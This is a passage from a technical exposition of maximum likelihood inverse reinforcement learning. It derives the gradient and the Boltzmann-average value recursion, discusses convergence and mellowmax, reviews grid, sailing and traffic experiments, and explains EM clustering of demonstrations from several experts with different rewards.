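The researcher supplies the states, actions, transitions, discount factor, features and demonstrations, and chooses $\beta$, a number of value-iteration steps $K$ and a step size $\alpha$. The weights start at random values. Each iteration first turns the current weights into rewards, $r_\theta(s,a) = \theta^\top\phi(s,a)$. It then sets $V_0(s) = 0$ everywhere and repeats three calculations for $i = 1,\dots,K$:

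$$\begin{aligned}
Q_i(s,a) &= r_\theta(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\,V_{i-1}(s'),\\
\pi_i(s,a) &= \frac{e^{\beta Q_i(s,a)}}{\sum_{b}e^{\beta Q_i(s,b)}},\\
V_i(s) &= \sum_a \pi_i(s,a)\,Q_i(s,a).
\end{aligned}$$

The final policy $\pi_K$ gives the log likelihood $L(\theta)$ of the recorded actions. The iteration ends by updating the weights with a gradient ascent step, $\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\nabla L$. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues used $K = 100$ and $\beta = 0.5$. Their version can also weight each trajectory, which matters only when there are several experts.

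The gradient is the laborious part, since $\theta$ affects $\pi_K$ through all $K$ steps. Vroman's thesis computes the derivatives in the same loop as the values. Write $\partial_j$ for the derivative with respect to weight $\theta_j$, and start from $\partial_j V_0 = 0$. After some simplification, each step adds

$$\begin{aligned}
\partial_j Q_i(s,a) &= \phi_j(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\,\partial_j V_{i-1}(s'),\\
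\partial_j \pi_i(s,a) &= \beta\,\pi_i(s,a)\Big[\partial_j Q_i(s,a) - \sum_b \pi_i(s,b)\,\partial_j Q_i(s,b)\Big],\\
\partial_j V_i(s) &= \sum_a \big[Q_i(s,a)\,\partial_j\pi_i(s,a) + \pi_i(s,a)\,\partial_j Q_i(s,a)\big].
\end{aligned}$$

Dividing $\partial_j\pi_K$ by $\pi_K$ and adding up over the recorded pairs gives

$$\partial_j L = \beta\sum_{(s,a)}\Big[\partial_j Q_K(s,a) - \sum_b\pi_K(s,b)\,\partial_j Q_K(s,b)\Big].$$

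The weight on a feature therefore rises when the recorded actions gain more from a higher weight than the policy's average action does.

A two-step example shows how later rewards affect the likelihood. A driver can leave the motorway, which ends the trip with a reward of 0, or continue. Continuing gives no immediate reward and brings the driver up behind the slow car from the earlier example, where changing lane has a reward of $\theta$ and staying behind has a reward of 0. Let $\theta = 1$, $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, and suppose the driver continues and then changes lane.

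At the slow car the two Q-values are 1 and 0, so the driver changes lane with probability 0.731 and $V = 0.731$, with derivative 0.928. One step earlier, continuing has a Q-value of $0.9 \times 0.731 = 0.658$, a derivative of 0.835 and a probability of 0.659. The probability of the record is $0.659 \times 0.731 = 0.482$. The decision to continue earns no reward itself, but it contributes $(1-0.659)\times 0.835 = 0.285$ to the gradient, more than the lane change, which contributes $1 - 0.731 = 0.269$. With a step size of 0.5, the weight rises to 1.28 and the probability of the record to 0.556.

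### An average in place of the maximum

MLIRL sets $V_i(s)$ to the average of the Q-values weighted by the Boltzmann probabilities, whereas ordinary value iteration would use the largest Q-value. For Q-values of 1 and 0 with $\beta = 1$, the maximum is 1, the Boltzmann average is 0.73 and the log-sum-exp used in causal entropy methods is $\log(e+1) \approx 1.31$.

These numbers reflect different assumptions about the expert's future. A value of 1 assumes that the driver will make no more mistakes, even though the model allows for mistakes in the present choice. Rawat and Rust criticized this inconsistency in Bayesian IRL. A driver with this error rate collects 0.73 on average, so by using that value MLIRL assumes the expert is equally fallible in present and later choices. The log-sum-exp adds the entropy of the choice, 0.58, to that average. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues justified the average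 on more practical grounds, because it makes the likelihood differentiable, whereas the maximum has a kink wherever the best action changes. They noted that other operators would also work.

The average does not rise when an action leads to more equally good routes. In the earlier example of three equally good routes, two begin with a right turn, but their average value is the same as the value of either one alone, so MLIRL still predicts the left-hand route half the time.

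More strangely, improving an option can lower the average. With $\beta = 5$ and Q-values of 1 and 0, the average is 0.993. If the worse option's Q-value rises from 0 to 0.5, the average falls to 0.962, because the driver now picks that option more often.

This can make the gradient point the wrong way. Suppose the recording of the motorway driver stops after the decision to continue, with $\beta = 1$ as before. A positive weight $\theta$ explains that decision best, but if the random starting weight is $-2$, the gradient pushes it further down. A driver with that weight still changes lane by mistake 12 per cent of the time. Lowering the weight makes the mistake worse but also rarer, and the net effect is to raise the value of continuing slightly. The weight then drifts towards minus infinity and the probability of the recording never exceeds one half, while a large positive weight would bring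 it close to 1. The maximum entropy likelihood has no false peaks of this kind.

### Does the recursion converge?

MLIRL always produces an answer when the number of steps is fixed. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues did not determine whether the values would converge if the steps continued forever.

Ordinary value iteration converges because the maximum is a *non-expansion*, meaning that if no Q-value changes by more than $\delta$, their maximum cannot change by more than $\delta$. Discounting then shrinks the difference at every step. Littman, who co-wrote the 2011 paper, showed in his 1996 thesis that the Boltzmann average lacks this property. With two actions, it can magnify a change by a factor of up to about 1.2. A discount factor below 0.83 offsets this, but most studies use 0.9 or more.

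Asadi and Littman (2016), in *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning*, answered the question with a counterexample that has two states, two actions and $\gamma = 0.98$. Around $\beta = 16.55$, the equations for the Q-values have two different solutions, and a learning algorithm that updated its estimates from random experience jumped back and forth between them. Such failures were uncommon in the 200 random decision problems they also generated. In eight of them, value iteration with the Boltzmann average had not stopped after 1,000 iterations, and three had more than one solution.

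Asadi and Littman proposed a replacement called *mellowmax*,

$$\text{mm}_\omega(x_1,\dots,x_n) = \frac{1}{\omega}\log\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n e^{\omega x_i}\Big),$$

and named MLIRL among the methods that might benefit from it. Mellowmax is a non-expansion, and it caused no failures on the same 200 problems. For Q-values of 1 and 0 with $\omega = 1$ it gives 0.62, which is the log-sum-exp minus $\log 2$. If every state has the same number of actions, subtracting this constant changes no choice. Putting mellowmax into MLIRL, and keeping the Boltzmann policy with $\beta = \omega$, would therefore give exactly the policy of maximum causal entropy IRL.

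For ordinary reinforcement learning, *Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Boltzmann Softmax Updates* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2019) proves that values computed with the Boltzmann average end up within $\log|A|/(\beta(1-\gamma))$ of the optimal ones, where $|A|$ is the number of actions. With four actions, $\beta = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the bound is about 28. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no value can exceed 10, so the bound is uninformative at MLIRL's setting. The paper also proves that the values converge to the optimal ones if $\beta$ grows without limit during the iteration. That helps when the goal is to find good behaviour, but in IRL it would again assume that the expert makes no mistakes in the future. Even without a useful guarantee, the Boltzmann average can work well in practice. *Revisiting the Softmax Bellman Operator* (2018) reports that deep Q-networks, which estimate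 Q-values with a neural network, scored better when the Boltzmann average replaced the maximum in their training targets.

The size of the magnification depends on $\beta$ times the gaps between Q-values. Those gaps widen as the weights grow during fitting, so a low $\beta$ alone does not make MLIRL safe.

### One path around the puddles

Babeş-Vroman and colleagues illustrated MLIRL with a 5-by-5 grid containing puddles. The expert walks once from the start to the goal, by a shortest path that touches no puddle. The three features mark ground, puddle and goal. MLIRL gives the goal the highest weight, since otherwise the expert would have gone elsewhere, and gives puddles a lower weight than ground. Under these weights the expert's path has a probability of 0.1662, whereas choosing among four directions at random would produce a given path of eight moves about once in 65,000 attempts.

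MLIRL gives puddles a low weight, even though an expert who didn't care about them could have missed them by luck. Suppose there are ten shortest paths and four of them stay dry. An expert indifferent to puddles takes the recorded path one time in ten, while one who avoids them takes it one time in four. The recorded path is 2.5 times as probable if the expert dislikes puddles, so the maximum likelihood reward includes that dislike. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues see this as MLIRL's way of handling the many rewards that fit the recorded path. A good reward must explain both why that path was a good one and why the expert did not do something else.

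A single walk is still weak evidence. If only one person in five minds puddles, a factor of 2.5 raises the probability that this person does to 38 per cent, so indifference remains more likely. MLIRL nevertheless returns a dislike of puddles. A few more dry walks would remove most of the doubt.

### Seven methods on one kind of grid

Babeş-Vroman and colleagues tested the algorithm on a grid of 16 by 16 cells, divided into 16 "macrocells" of 4 by 4. Sixteen features indicate which macrocell the agent is in. The agent can move in the four compass directions, and each move has a 30 per cent chance of causing a random transition. Random weights make some macrocells more desirable than others. Each demonstration follows the optimal policy for these weights and stops after 60 steps. The researchers varied the number of demonstrations and averaged the results over five repetitions.

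The researchers compared MLIRL with maximum entropy IRL, policy matching, projection, MWAL, LPAL and a second new method, LPIRL. Every linear program has a dual, a second program with the same optimal value but different unknowns. LPIRL solves the dual of LPAL's program, whose unknowns are the state values and the reward weights. It therefore returns a reward, which LPAL does not, and can generalize to states the expert never visited. The researchers found it less stable than LPAL, which optimizes the policy directly.

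With 30 or more demonstrations, MLIRL collected more of the true reward than the other six algorithms. When Vroman repeated the experiment with some changes for the thesis, the ranking was different.

| | Babeş-Vroman and colleagues, 2011 | Vroman, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse temperature β | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Entropy method | Maximum entropy | Maximum causal entropy |
| Best results | MLIRL | MLIRL and policy matching |
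| Also good | LPAL and LPIRL | LPAL |
| Result of the entropy method | Lagged behind | Fairly high reward, very low likelihood |

The tie with policy matching is unsurprising because a single set of weights can explain every state here, so the two methods should produce similar results.

The entropy results are harder to interpret. In 2011 the researchers suggested that maximum entropy IRL needs longer demonstrations. In the thesis, the causal version gave its largest weight to the macrocell that was second best for the expert, and the log likelihood of the demonstrations fell to around $-200$. But Vroman ran the causal version for 100 iterations and all the other methods for 1,000. Its model of the expert differs from MLIRL's only in the operator, so unfinished optimization is a plausible reason for the large gap.

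Two choices in the set-up may have favoured MLIRL. When a method returned only a reward, the researchers used the Boltzmann formula to convert it into behaviour, so a reward with the right proportions but small weights would produce nearly random behaviour. MLIRL and policy matching adjust the size of their weights to suit this formula, but LPIRL does not. Vroman also tried several numbers of iterations and kept the one with the best results. When demonstrations are flawless, the number of iterations determines the size of the weights, so this amounts to tuning an important setting.

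Five repetitions are enough to detect only large differences, because a 95 per cent confidence interval for their average extends about 1.24 standard deviations to either side. All five come from one family of tasks, in which the true reward is exactly linear in features the learner already has, and the learner knows the transitions. The experiment shows that MLIRL works and beats some older methods under those conditions, but the ranking of the top methods is uncertain.

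### A narrow passage and a sailing boat

Ratia, Montesano and Martinez-Cantin (2012), in *On the Performance of Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, objected to testing on grids with random rewards because a learner can do well on them just by finding the most valuable spot. They designed two grids in which the route matters, added a sailing task, and compared a likelihood method from 2009 with policy matching and MWAL. They were separate from the group behind the 2011 paper, though Montesano had co-invented the 2009 method.

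That method computes Q-values with the ordinary maximum, which simplifies the gradient. Wherever the best action is unique, a tiny change in the weights leaves the best policy unchanged. The derivative of a Q-value with respect to $\theta_j$ is then the expected discounted total of feature $j$ under the best policy. Ratia and colleagues computed it by repeated substitution, by inverting a matrix, and by a crude approximation based on looking one step ahead.

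In one grid, the agent had to follow a narrow passage beside a pit to reach a good corner. The expert collected a reward of 0.996 and the likelihood method 0.987. The other two methods collected more than 0.95, but their results varied more between runs because they sometimes got stuck in poor solutions. In the other grid, where the agent had to keep to marked paths, all three methods nearly equalled the expert. The one-step shortcut barely affected the likelihood method, but MWAL failed with it on both grids.

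The methods differed much more on the sailing problem, where a boat has to reach a goal quickly in changing wind. The reward has six features. The weight for sailing directly into the wind is $-100{,}000$, while the other weights lie between $-1$ and $-4$. Each method received 5,120 expert trajectories, and the results are averages over ten runs. The ranges cover the three ways of computing the derivative.

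| Method | True reward (expert: −11.76) | States where the learned action matches the expert's |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | −11.76 | 93.9–94.5% |
| Policy matching | −416 to −2,035 | 90.9–93.9% |
| MWAL | −395 to −16,814 | 83.9–86.3% |

With the one-step shortcut, policy matching agreed with the expert in 93.9 per cent of states and the likelihood method in 94.5 per cent, but policy matching lost about 400 more in reward. Each move into the wind carries a penalty of 100,000, so the difference amounts to roughly one extra such move every 250 trips. The percentage of matching actions barely reflects this difference.

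This is better evidence for likelihood than the macrocell grid, because the tasks vary and penalize specific errors, but one result is unexplained. Repeated substitution and matrix inversion should give the same derivative, yet MWAL scored $-15,440$ with one and $-395$ with the other. Ratia and colleagues said this needed further investigation. The speed gains are clearer. On the sailing task, 100 iterations of the likelihood method took 332 seconds with repeated substitution, 53 with matrix inversion and 35 with the shortcut.

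### Learning without a transition model

All these versions need to know the transitions. Jain (2017), in *Maximum Likelihood Approach For Model-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, removed that requirement by using Q-learning, which updates a Q-value after each observed move from $s$ to $s'$. Ordinary Q-learning uses the maximum Q-value in $s'$. Jain replaced it with a plain average over the actions:

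$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,Q(s,a) + \eta\Big(r_\theta(s,a) + \frac{\gamma}{|A|}\sum_{a'}Q(s',a')\Big),$$

where $\eta$ is a learning rate. The observed moves take the place of $T$. A plain average is smooth and a non-expansion, so the updates settle for any fixed weights. For Q-values of 1 and 0 it gives 0.5, the value for someone who acts at random from the next step on. The policy for the current step is still a Boltzmann policy, so the inconsistency in the model of the expert returns in a more extreme form.

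Jain reported much higher likelihoods than MLIRL on a small grid, but had generated the demonstrations by moving the agent at random, so there was no real goal to recover. Jain, Doshi and Banerjee ran a fairer test in *Model-Free IRL Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2019). They compared Vroman's own MLIRL code with the plain average, a model-free version of the Boltzmann average, and relative entropy IRL, an older model-free method that needs extra trajectories from a random policy. On a 5 by 5 grid of coloured cells, the expert heads for the nearest corner and avoids blue cells. In one variant, the agent slips sideways 10 per cent of the time.

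| Method | Log likelihood, no slips | Weight on blue | Log likelihood, slips | Weight on blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLIRL | −36.5 | −49.1 | −45.1 | −71.6 |
| Plain average | −29.3 | 0.03 | −40.5 | 151.4 |
| Boltzmann average, model-free | −40.4 | 0.02 | −57.4 | 11.3 |
| Relative entropy | −43.6 | −3.1 | −72.1 | −0.5 |

The plain average gave the demonstrations the highest likelihood in both variants, but it recovered the wrong reward in the variant with slips. Without slips, its weight on blue stayed near zero while the other colours got weights of 92 or more, so it at least ranked blue as the least attractive colour. With slips, it rated blue above one of the colours that the expert crossed willingly. MLIRL can infer from the transition model that blue cells were within reach and that the expert entered them only by accident, whereas a model-free method cannot distinguish slips from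 choices. On the macrocell grid, methods that gave the demonstrations a higher likelihood had mostly earned more reward too, but this relationship is unreliable when the methods model the expert's future differently.

The learned weights varied widely between the 30 runs, which Jain and colleagues took as a sign that different runs had reached different local peaks. Their figures for MLIRL suggest a simpler explanation, that the runs reached the same proportions between the weights but stopped at different overall sizes. This would explain why the standard deviation of each of its five weights is about a third of the average in both variants. Jain and colleagues also found that a high $\beta$ made the gradients explode, in MLIRL as well as in their own methods, and set $\beta$ to 0.01 throughout.

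They then turned to real traffic, with 12 recordings of drivers who accelerated often as another car tried to merge onto a Californian freeway. MLIRL did worst, with a log likelihood of $-1,927$ against $-1,891$ for the plain average. It relied on transitions for 1,250 states estimated from the recordings and rough physics, and it stopped within 25 iterations in every run, so its score reflects the poor transition model at least as much as the algorithm. The plain average did have trouble with local peaks here. In 40 per cent of its runs, travel time had the largest weight, and these runs fitted slightly better than the average run, in which safety had the largest weight.

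## Several experts with different rewards, 2011

Fitting one reward to all the demonstrations fails when the experts want different things. Suppose one driver changes lane behind a slow car nine times in ten, and another does so once in ten. The pooled record shows a lane change half the time, so the best single weight is zero, which describes a driver with no preference and fits neither of them. Fitting a separate reward to each trajectory avoids this problem but leaves very little data for each reward.

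Babeş-Vroman and colleagues assumed that $N$ trajectories come from at most $K$ *intentions*, where $K < N$, and that each intention has its own reward weights $\theta_k$. Each trajectory follows a single, unlabelled intention. The learner must group the trajectories by intention and infer the rewards at the same time. It then receives one more trajectory and must act well under the reward of whoever produced it. One motivating case was surveillance in a train station, where travellers buy tickets and go to their trains while other people wait to pick up passengers. One person can also have several intentions, such as driving carefully to the shop one day and rushing to a meeting the next.

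### Different goals or different skill

Babeş-Vroman and colleagues point out that most earlier work on multiple experts assumed that the experts share a reward and differ only in reliability. In one example Vroman describes, engineers taught a helicopter to fly from several flawed demonstrations by treating each flight as a noisy copy of one ideal trajectory and estimating that trajectory. This makes sense only if every pilot was attempting the same manoeuvre. More recently, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) used the set of feasible rewards, instead of a likelihood, to learn from several imperfect demonstrators.

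In the Boltzmann model, the inverse temperature $\beta$ represents skill, and the ratios between the weights $\theta$ represent the goal. Since only the product $\beta\theta$ affects behaviour, halving all the weights keeps the goal but produces more mistakes. MLIRL fixes $\beta$ but not the size of the weights, so with several clusters it can separate a steady driver from an erratic one even though both have the same goal.

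Zhu, Fang and Zheng (2026), in *TRAIL-IRL*, separate goals from skill by giving every reward vector length 1 and pairing each of $K$ rewards with each of $H$ temperatures (values of $1/\beta$). They prove that a common-temperature mixture of $KH$ rewards cannot reproduce this model, but the proof requires those rewards to have length 1 as well. If the lengths are free, dividing a reward by its temperature gives the same behaviour at temperature 1. EM with MLIRL could therefore represent the same groups, but it would need more parameters and would not show which groups share a goal. With five features, four rewards and three temperatures, the paired model has 30 free parameters, while twelve unrelated clusters have 71.

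Zhu and colleagues applied their method to 140 autumn journeys by 79 white storks and found four rewards and three temperatures. Younger birds were more likely to be assigned to a group that flew southwest, and older birds to one that stayed in the north. They also prove that sufficiently long trajectories determine the groups uniquely. For a map with 7,893 cells, the proof guarantees this at about 189,000 daily steps, whereas the storks' journeys averaged about 74. Shorter records may still be enough, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary. In *Nonparametric Identification of Finite Mixture Models of Dynamic Discrete Choices* (2009), Kasahara and Shimotsu show that three periods can identify hidden types in a simple case, if circumstances vary enough and the types respond to them differently.

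### Sorting and fitting in turn

Let $\rho_k$ be the *prior* of cluster $k$, meaning the share of trajectories that come from intention $k$, and let $P_k(\xi)=\prod_{(s,a)\in\xi}\pi_{\theta_k}(s,a)$ be the probability of the actions in trajectory $\xi$ under that intention. Since the intention behind each trajectory is unknown, the log likelihood adds up the possibilities:

$$L(\rho,\theta)=\sum_{i=1}^N \log\sum_{k=1}^K \rho_k P_k(\xi_i).$$

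The sum inside the logarithm makes this hard to maximize directly, because the best weights for one cluster depend on all the others. With known labels, the problem would split into $K$ ordinary IRL problems. Expectation-maximization (EM) replaces the missing labels with probabilities $z_{ik}$, called *responsibilities*, which sum to 1 for each trajectory. Because the logarithm is concave,

$$\log\sum_k \rho_kP_k(\xi_i)\;\ge\;\sum_k z_{ik}\log\frac{\rho_kP_k(\xi_i)}{z_{ik}},$$

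and the two sides are equal when $z_{ik}$ is proportional to $\rho_kP_k(\xi_i)$. The *E-step* therefore multiplies the action probabilities by the cluster's prior and normalizes:

$$z_{ik}=\frac{\rho_k\prod_{(s,a)\in\xi_i}\pi_{\theta_k}(s,a)}{\sum_j\rho_j\prod_{(s,a)\in\xi_i}\pi_{\theta_j}(s,a)}.$$

The transition probabilities are the same for every intention, so they cancel.

The *M-step* holds the responsibilities fixed and raises the right-hand side of the inequality. Summed over the trajectories, the part that depends on the parameters is

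$$\sum_{i,k} z_{ik}\log\rho_k\;+\;\sum_{i,k} z_{ik}\sum_{(s,a)\in\xi_i}\log\pi_{\theta_k}(s,a).$$

The first term contains only the priors. Maximizing it subject to the priors summing to 1 gives $\rho_k=\frac1N\sum_i z_{ik}$, the average responsibility of cluster $k$. The second term splits into one MLIRL objective per cluster, with trajectory $i$ weighted by $z_{ik}$.

The E-step makes the bound equal to the log likelihood, and the M-step raises the bound, so the likelihood cannot fall from one round to the next, even if the M-step only improves the weights without finding the best ones. Zhu and colleagues accept a new reward only if it does not lower the objective. The 2011 pseudocode has no such check and restarts MLIRL from random weights in every M-step, so a round can lower the likelihood. Starting from the previous weights and rejecting steps that lower the objective would fix this.

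For a worked E-step, take a cluster of hurried drivers and a cluster of cautious drivers with equal priors. A recorded trajectory has three actions. Their probabilities are 0.8, 0.8 and 0.5 under the hurried reward, and 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5 under the cautious one. The products are 0.32 and 0.10, so the responsibilities are

$$\frac{0.5\times0.32}{0.5\times0.32+0.5\times0.10}\approx0.76\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.24.$$

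The third action has no effect because both clusters give it the same probability. If only a quarter of drivers were hurried, the first responsibility would drop to 0.52.

Suppose a second trajectory has responsibilities of 0.10 and 0.90. The M-step then sets the priors to 0.43 and 0.57. When MLIRL refits the hurried reward, it weights each action in the first trajectory by 0.76 and each action in the second by 0.10.

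The algorithm assigns a long trajectory almost entirely to one cluster. If the driver repeated the same pattern for 60 steps, the trajectory would be about 13 billion times as probable under the hurried reward. A trajectory assigned to the wrong cluster early on can then stay there, because the cluster's reward adapts to fit it.

The method's main computational burden is solving the decision problem again for each cluster at every gradient step. In the same year, economists Arcidiacono and Miller (2011) presented a method that needs less computation in *Conditional Choice Probability Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models With Unobserved Heterogeneity*. They also used EM to handle hidden types, but avoided full solutions by working from estimated choice probabilities. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) calls the 2011 formulation foundational. It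 also notes that EM-based IRL has remained limited to discrete states with few features, and adapts EM to the continuous data that hospitals and tutoring software collect.

### Acting for someone new

When a new trajectory $\xi_E$ arrives, another E-step gives the probability $p_k$ that it came from each cluster. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues then average the rewards,

$$r'(s,a)=\sum_k p_k\,r_{\theta_k}(s,a),$$

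and use the best policy for $r'$. With linear rewards this amounts to averaging the weights.

To see why this maximizes expected reward, let $x_\pi(s,a)$ be the occupancy measure of policy $\pi$. The value of the policy under reward $r$ is $\sum_{s,a}x_\pi(s,a)\,r(s,a)$, so its expected value over the clusters is

$$\sum_k p_k\sum_{s,a}x_\pi(s,a)\,r_{\theta_k}(s,a)=\sum_{s,a}x_\pi(s,a)\,r'(s,a).$$

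The policy that is optimal for the average reward therefore also has the highest average value across the rewards. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had proved the same result for any fixed distribution over rewards.

The result assumes that all the rewards use the same units, which IRL does not ensure. Suppose the new driver is hurried with probability 0.76 and cautious otherwise. The hurried reward favours overtaking by 1, and the cautious reward favours staying behind by 4. The average favours staying behind, since $0.76\times1-0.24\times4=-0.20$. This would be reasonable if cautious drivers cared four times as much. But flawless demonstrations push the weights up for as long as the gradient ascent runs, so the factor of four may arise only because the cautious drivers were more consistent. Scaling each reward's weights to the same length removes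 this effect, but it assumes that everyone cares equally strongly.

The average reward can also favour a compromise that no expert would choose. Suppose a taxi passenger is equally likely to want the hospital or the station. The right destination is worth 1, the wrong one 0, and a bus stop halfway between them 0.6. The average reward is 0.5 for either destination and 0.6 for the bus stop, so a driver who maximises it goes to the bus stop. This is the best choice if the driver must decide without knowing which destination the passenger wants, but it imitates neither kind of passenger.

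If asking the passenger reduces the reward by 0.1, the taxi can ask and then go to the right place, for a total of 0.9. Under a policy computed from the average reward, the taxi never asks, because the calculation treats the probabilities as fixed and so includes the penalty for asking but not the benefit. Updating the probabilities during the trip would help, but the taxi still wouldn't act just to learn more. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) addresses a related problem in which the expert can see things the learner can't, and so never demonstrates how to find them out. Its method keeps the whole distribution over rewards and computes a policy that can gather information.

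Averaging also assumes that the new person has one of the intentions already identified. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions* (Choi and Kim, 2012) drops this assumption and lets a new trajectory have its own reward.

### Two walkers among the puddles

Babeş-Vroman and colleagues first tested the clustering on a 5-by-5 grid with puddles. One expert always avoids the puddles on the way to the goal, and the other ignores them. The data were five trajectories from the first expert and seven from the second. The researchers set $K=5$ to leave some flexibility and ran ten rounds of EM.

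The five clusters contained only two distinct policies, which matched those of the two experts. EM assigned the clear trajectories correctly and divided the ambiguous ones between clusters. After the first round, it gave one ambiguous path by the expert who ignored puddles a 0.3 probability of coming from the expert who avoided them.

A divided assignment is correct for such a path. Unlike MLIRL on its own, EM also estimates how many walkers dislike puddles. If five walkers in twelve avoid puddles and, as in the earlier example, they are 2.5 times as likely as the others to take a dry path, one dry walk raises the probability that a walker avoids puddles from 42 to 64 per cent, which leaves considerable doubt.

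The duplicate clusters do not affect the averaged reward, because their probabilities add up to what a single cluster would have received, but they matter when identifying which expert produced a trajectory. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues identified the two experts by hand.

### Four styles of driving

The second test used the highway simulator. One person acted out four styles:

- Safe: avoids collisions and stays on the road.
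- Student: avoids collisions but doesn't mind leaving the road.
- Demolition: hits every car but stays on the road.
- Nasty: hits every car and doesn't mind leaving the road.

The version in Vroman's thesis has three 60-step trajectories for each style, or 12 trajectories in total. Vroman ran five rounds of EM with $K=5$ and used different IRL methods in the M-step. The new trajectory came from the Student style. The table gives the expected value difference, which is the true reward lost, over ten runs.

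| Method | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| EM with MLIRL | 0.32 | 0.05 |
| EM with maximum causal entropy | 0.44 | 0.01 |
| EM with LPAL | 1.37 | 0.19 |
| One reward for all the data | 1.45 | – |
| EM with projection | 1.50 | 0.57 |
| EM with policy matching | 1.71 | 0.02 |
| EM with LPIRL | 1.78 | 0 |
| EM with MWAL | 1.78 | 0.01 |

Clustering greatly helped the two likelihood-based methods, but four of the others did worse with it than with all the data pooled. This is understandable because those four do not maximize the likelihood in the M-step, so EM's guarantee of steady improvement does not apply to them. The pooled reward probably did badly because two of the styles seek collisions and the other two avoid them.

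These figures do not appear in the 2011 paper, which reports an earlier version of the test with $K=6$, ten rounds of EM and recordings of between ten seconds and two minutes. It plots the reward collected instead of the reward lost. MLIRL and maximum entropy IRL again performed best. The paper also includes a comparison, missing from the thesis, with a learner that used only the new trajectory. EM with either likelihood method did better than this learner, so the earlier drivers' recordings were useful.

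Both versions tested only the Student style, so they don't show how well EM would work for the other three. All the demonstrations came from one person acting out different styles, which should be easier to separate than real drivers' habits. The pooled method has no standard deviation, which suggests that the ten runs used the same recordings and differed only in their random starting weights. If so, the small deviations don't show how the results would change with other drivers.

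### When EM settles on the wrong groups

EM never lowers the likelihood, but it can stop at a local maximum. If all the clusters start with the same weights, for example, every trajectory fits them equally well, so they all receive the same update and never separate. Random starting weights avoid this but can lead to other poor solutions, such as one cluster covering two styles while two clusters share a third.

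Choi and Kim found this problem in a highway test with three 40-step trajectories for each of three driving styles. With the correct $K=3$, EM with MLIRL lost an average of 4.53 in true reward and used only 2.2 clusters. With $K=6$, it lost 0.89 and used 3.1. Fitting a separate reward to every trajectory lost only 0.52, so clustering did worse than no clustering. The extra clusters presumably helped because a style left without one cluster could still be assigned to another.

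They also recorded four styles of play in a Mario game, with three trajectories each. EM failed to group the trajectories by player even after 100 restarts. That test used relative entropy IRL in the M-step because only a simulator was available. Theory supports Choi and Kim's diagnosis, although they were promoting a competing method. In *Local Maxima in the Likelihood of Gaussian Mixture Models*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2016) showed that the likelihood of a mixture of three or more bell curves can have local maxima arbitrarily worse than the best solution, even with well-separated components and unlimited data. The probability that EM reaches a bad solution from a random start approaches 1 as the number of components grows. Their theorem does not cover mixtures of rewards, but it shows that more data alone need not solve the problem.

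*LiMIIRL* (Snoswell, Singh and Ye, 2021) proposed a simple way to choose better starting weights. It adds up the discounted features along each trajectory and clusters the resulting vectors with an ordinary algorithm such as k-means. The share of trajectories in each cluster gives the starting priors. The starting weights are either the cluster's average feature vector or the result of running IRL on the cluster. EM then continues as usual.

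The average feature vector works as a starting point because maximum entropy IRL gives trajectory $\xi$ a probability that grows with $e^{\theta^\top\phi(\xi)}$. If the features are centred on zero, weights that point towards a group's average favour trajectories from that group.

Snoswell and colleagues tested this on a grid where each of three kinds of traveller prefers a different terrain, using 100 demonstrations and 100 random maps. The *generalized expected value difference* in the table compares the set of learned rewards with the true set. It pairs learned rewards with true ones, splitting them in proportion to their priors, to minimize the total loss. Duplicate rewards like those in the puddle test therefore add no error.

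| Starting point | Rounds of EM | Negative log likelihood | Clustering error (0 is perfect) | Generalized expected value difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 17.2 | 20.05 | 0.13 | 6.75 |
| Feature clusters, average features | 5.1 | 19.76 | 0.04 | 4.49 |
| Feature clusters, IRL on each | 3.4 | 19.65 | 0.03 | 3.70 |
| True labels supplied | – | 19.65 | 0.04 | 3.65 |

Starting EM from feature clusters, with IRL run on each cluster, reduced the reward error by 45 per cent and did about as well as knowing the true labels. The likelihoods barely differ, which is a problem for the usual remedy of restarting EM many times and keeping the most likely result. Snoswell and colleagues observed that many local solutions have nearly equal likelihoods but rewards of very different quality.

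They prove that the starting point is "near-optimal" if typical trajectories from different experts are well separated, but "near-optimal" here means only that the next round of EM will hardly change the responsibilities. This is a weak guarantee, because a poor local maximum has the same property. They guard against wrong groups by assuming that the first clustering is mostly correct. That assumption can fail, because a driver with one goal collects different features in light and dense traffic, and two drivers with different goals may behave alike when the road is empty.

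On taxi routes from Porto, with 292,604 road segments as states, starting with IRL on each cluster reduced training time from 198 to 68 minutes. Starting with average features increased it to 243 minutes, which Snoswell and colleagues attributed to overlapping groups. The final likelihoods were similar. Nobody knows the drivers' true rewards, so the experiment cannot show that the learned rewards were better.

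### Choosing the number of clusters

The researcher still has to choose $K$. The highest achievable likelihood never falls when $K$ increases, so likelihood alone can't determine how many clusters to use. The *Bayesian information criterion* (BIC) subtracts a penalty from the log likelihood for every free parameter. In the highway test, another cluster adds four parameters (three weights and a prior). With 12 trajectories, it improves the BIC score only if the log likelihood rises by more than $\frac{4}{2}\ln 12\approx5$.

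Zhu and colleagues used BIC to choose the numbers of rewards and temperatures. Both numbers were correct in 90 to 100 per cent of simulation runs, but these used 300 trajectories of 1,000 steps, far more data than the highway test. When trajectories had only ten steps, using more trajectories improved the estimated rewards but hardly improved the sorting. On the stork data, four rewards scored better than three by only 1.75 BIC points, or odds of roughly 2.4 to 1. EM can also get stuck at a poor solution, which makes that value of $K$ score worse on BIC than it should, so Zhu and colleagues ran EM from many starting points.

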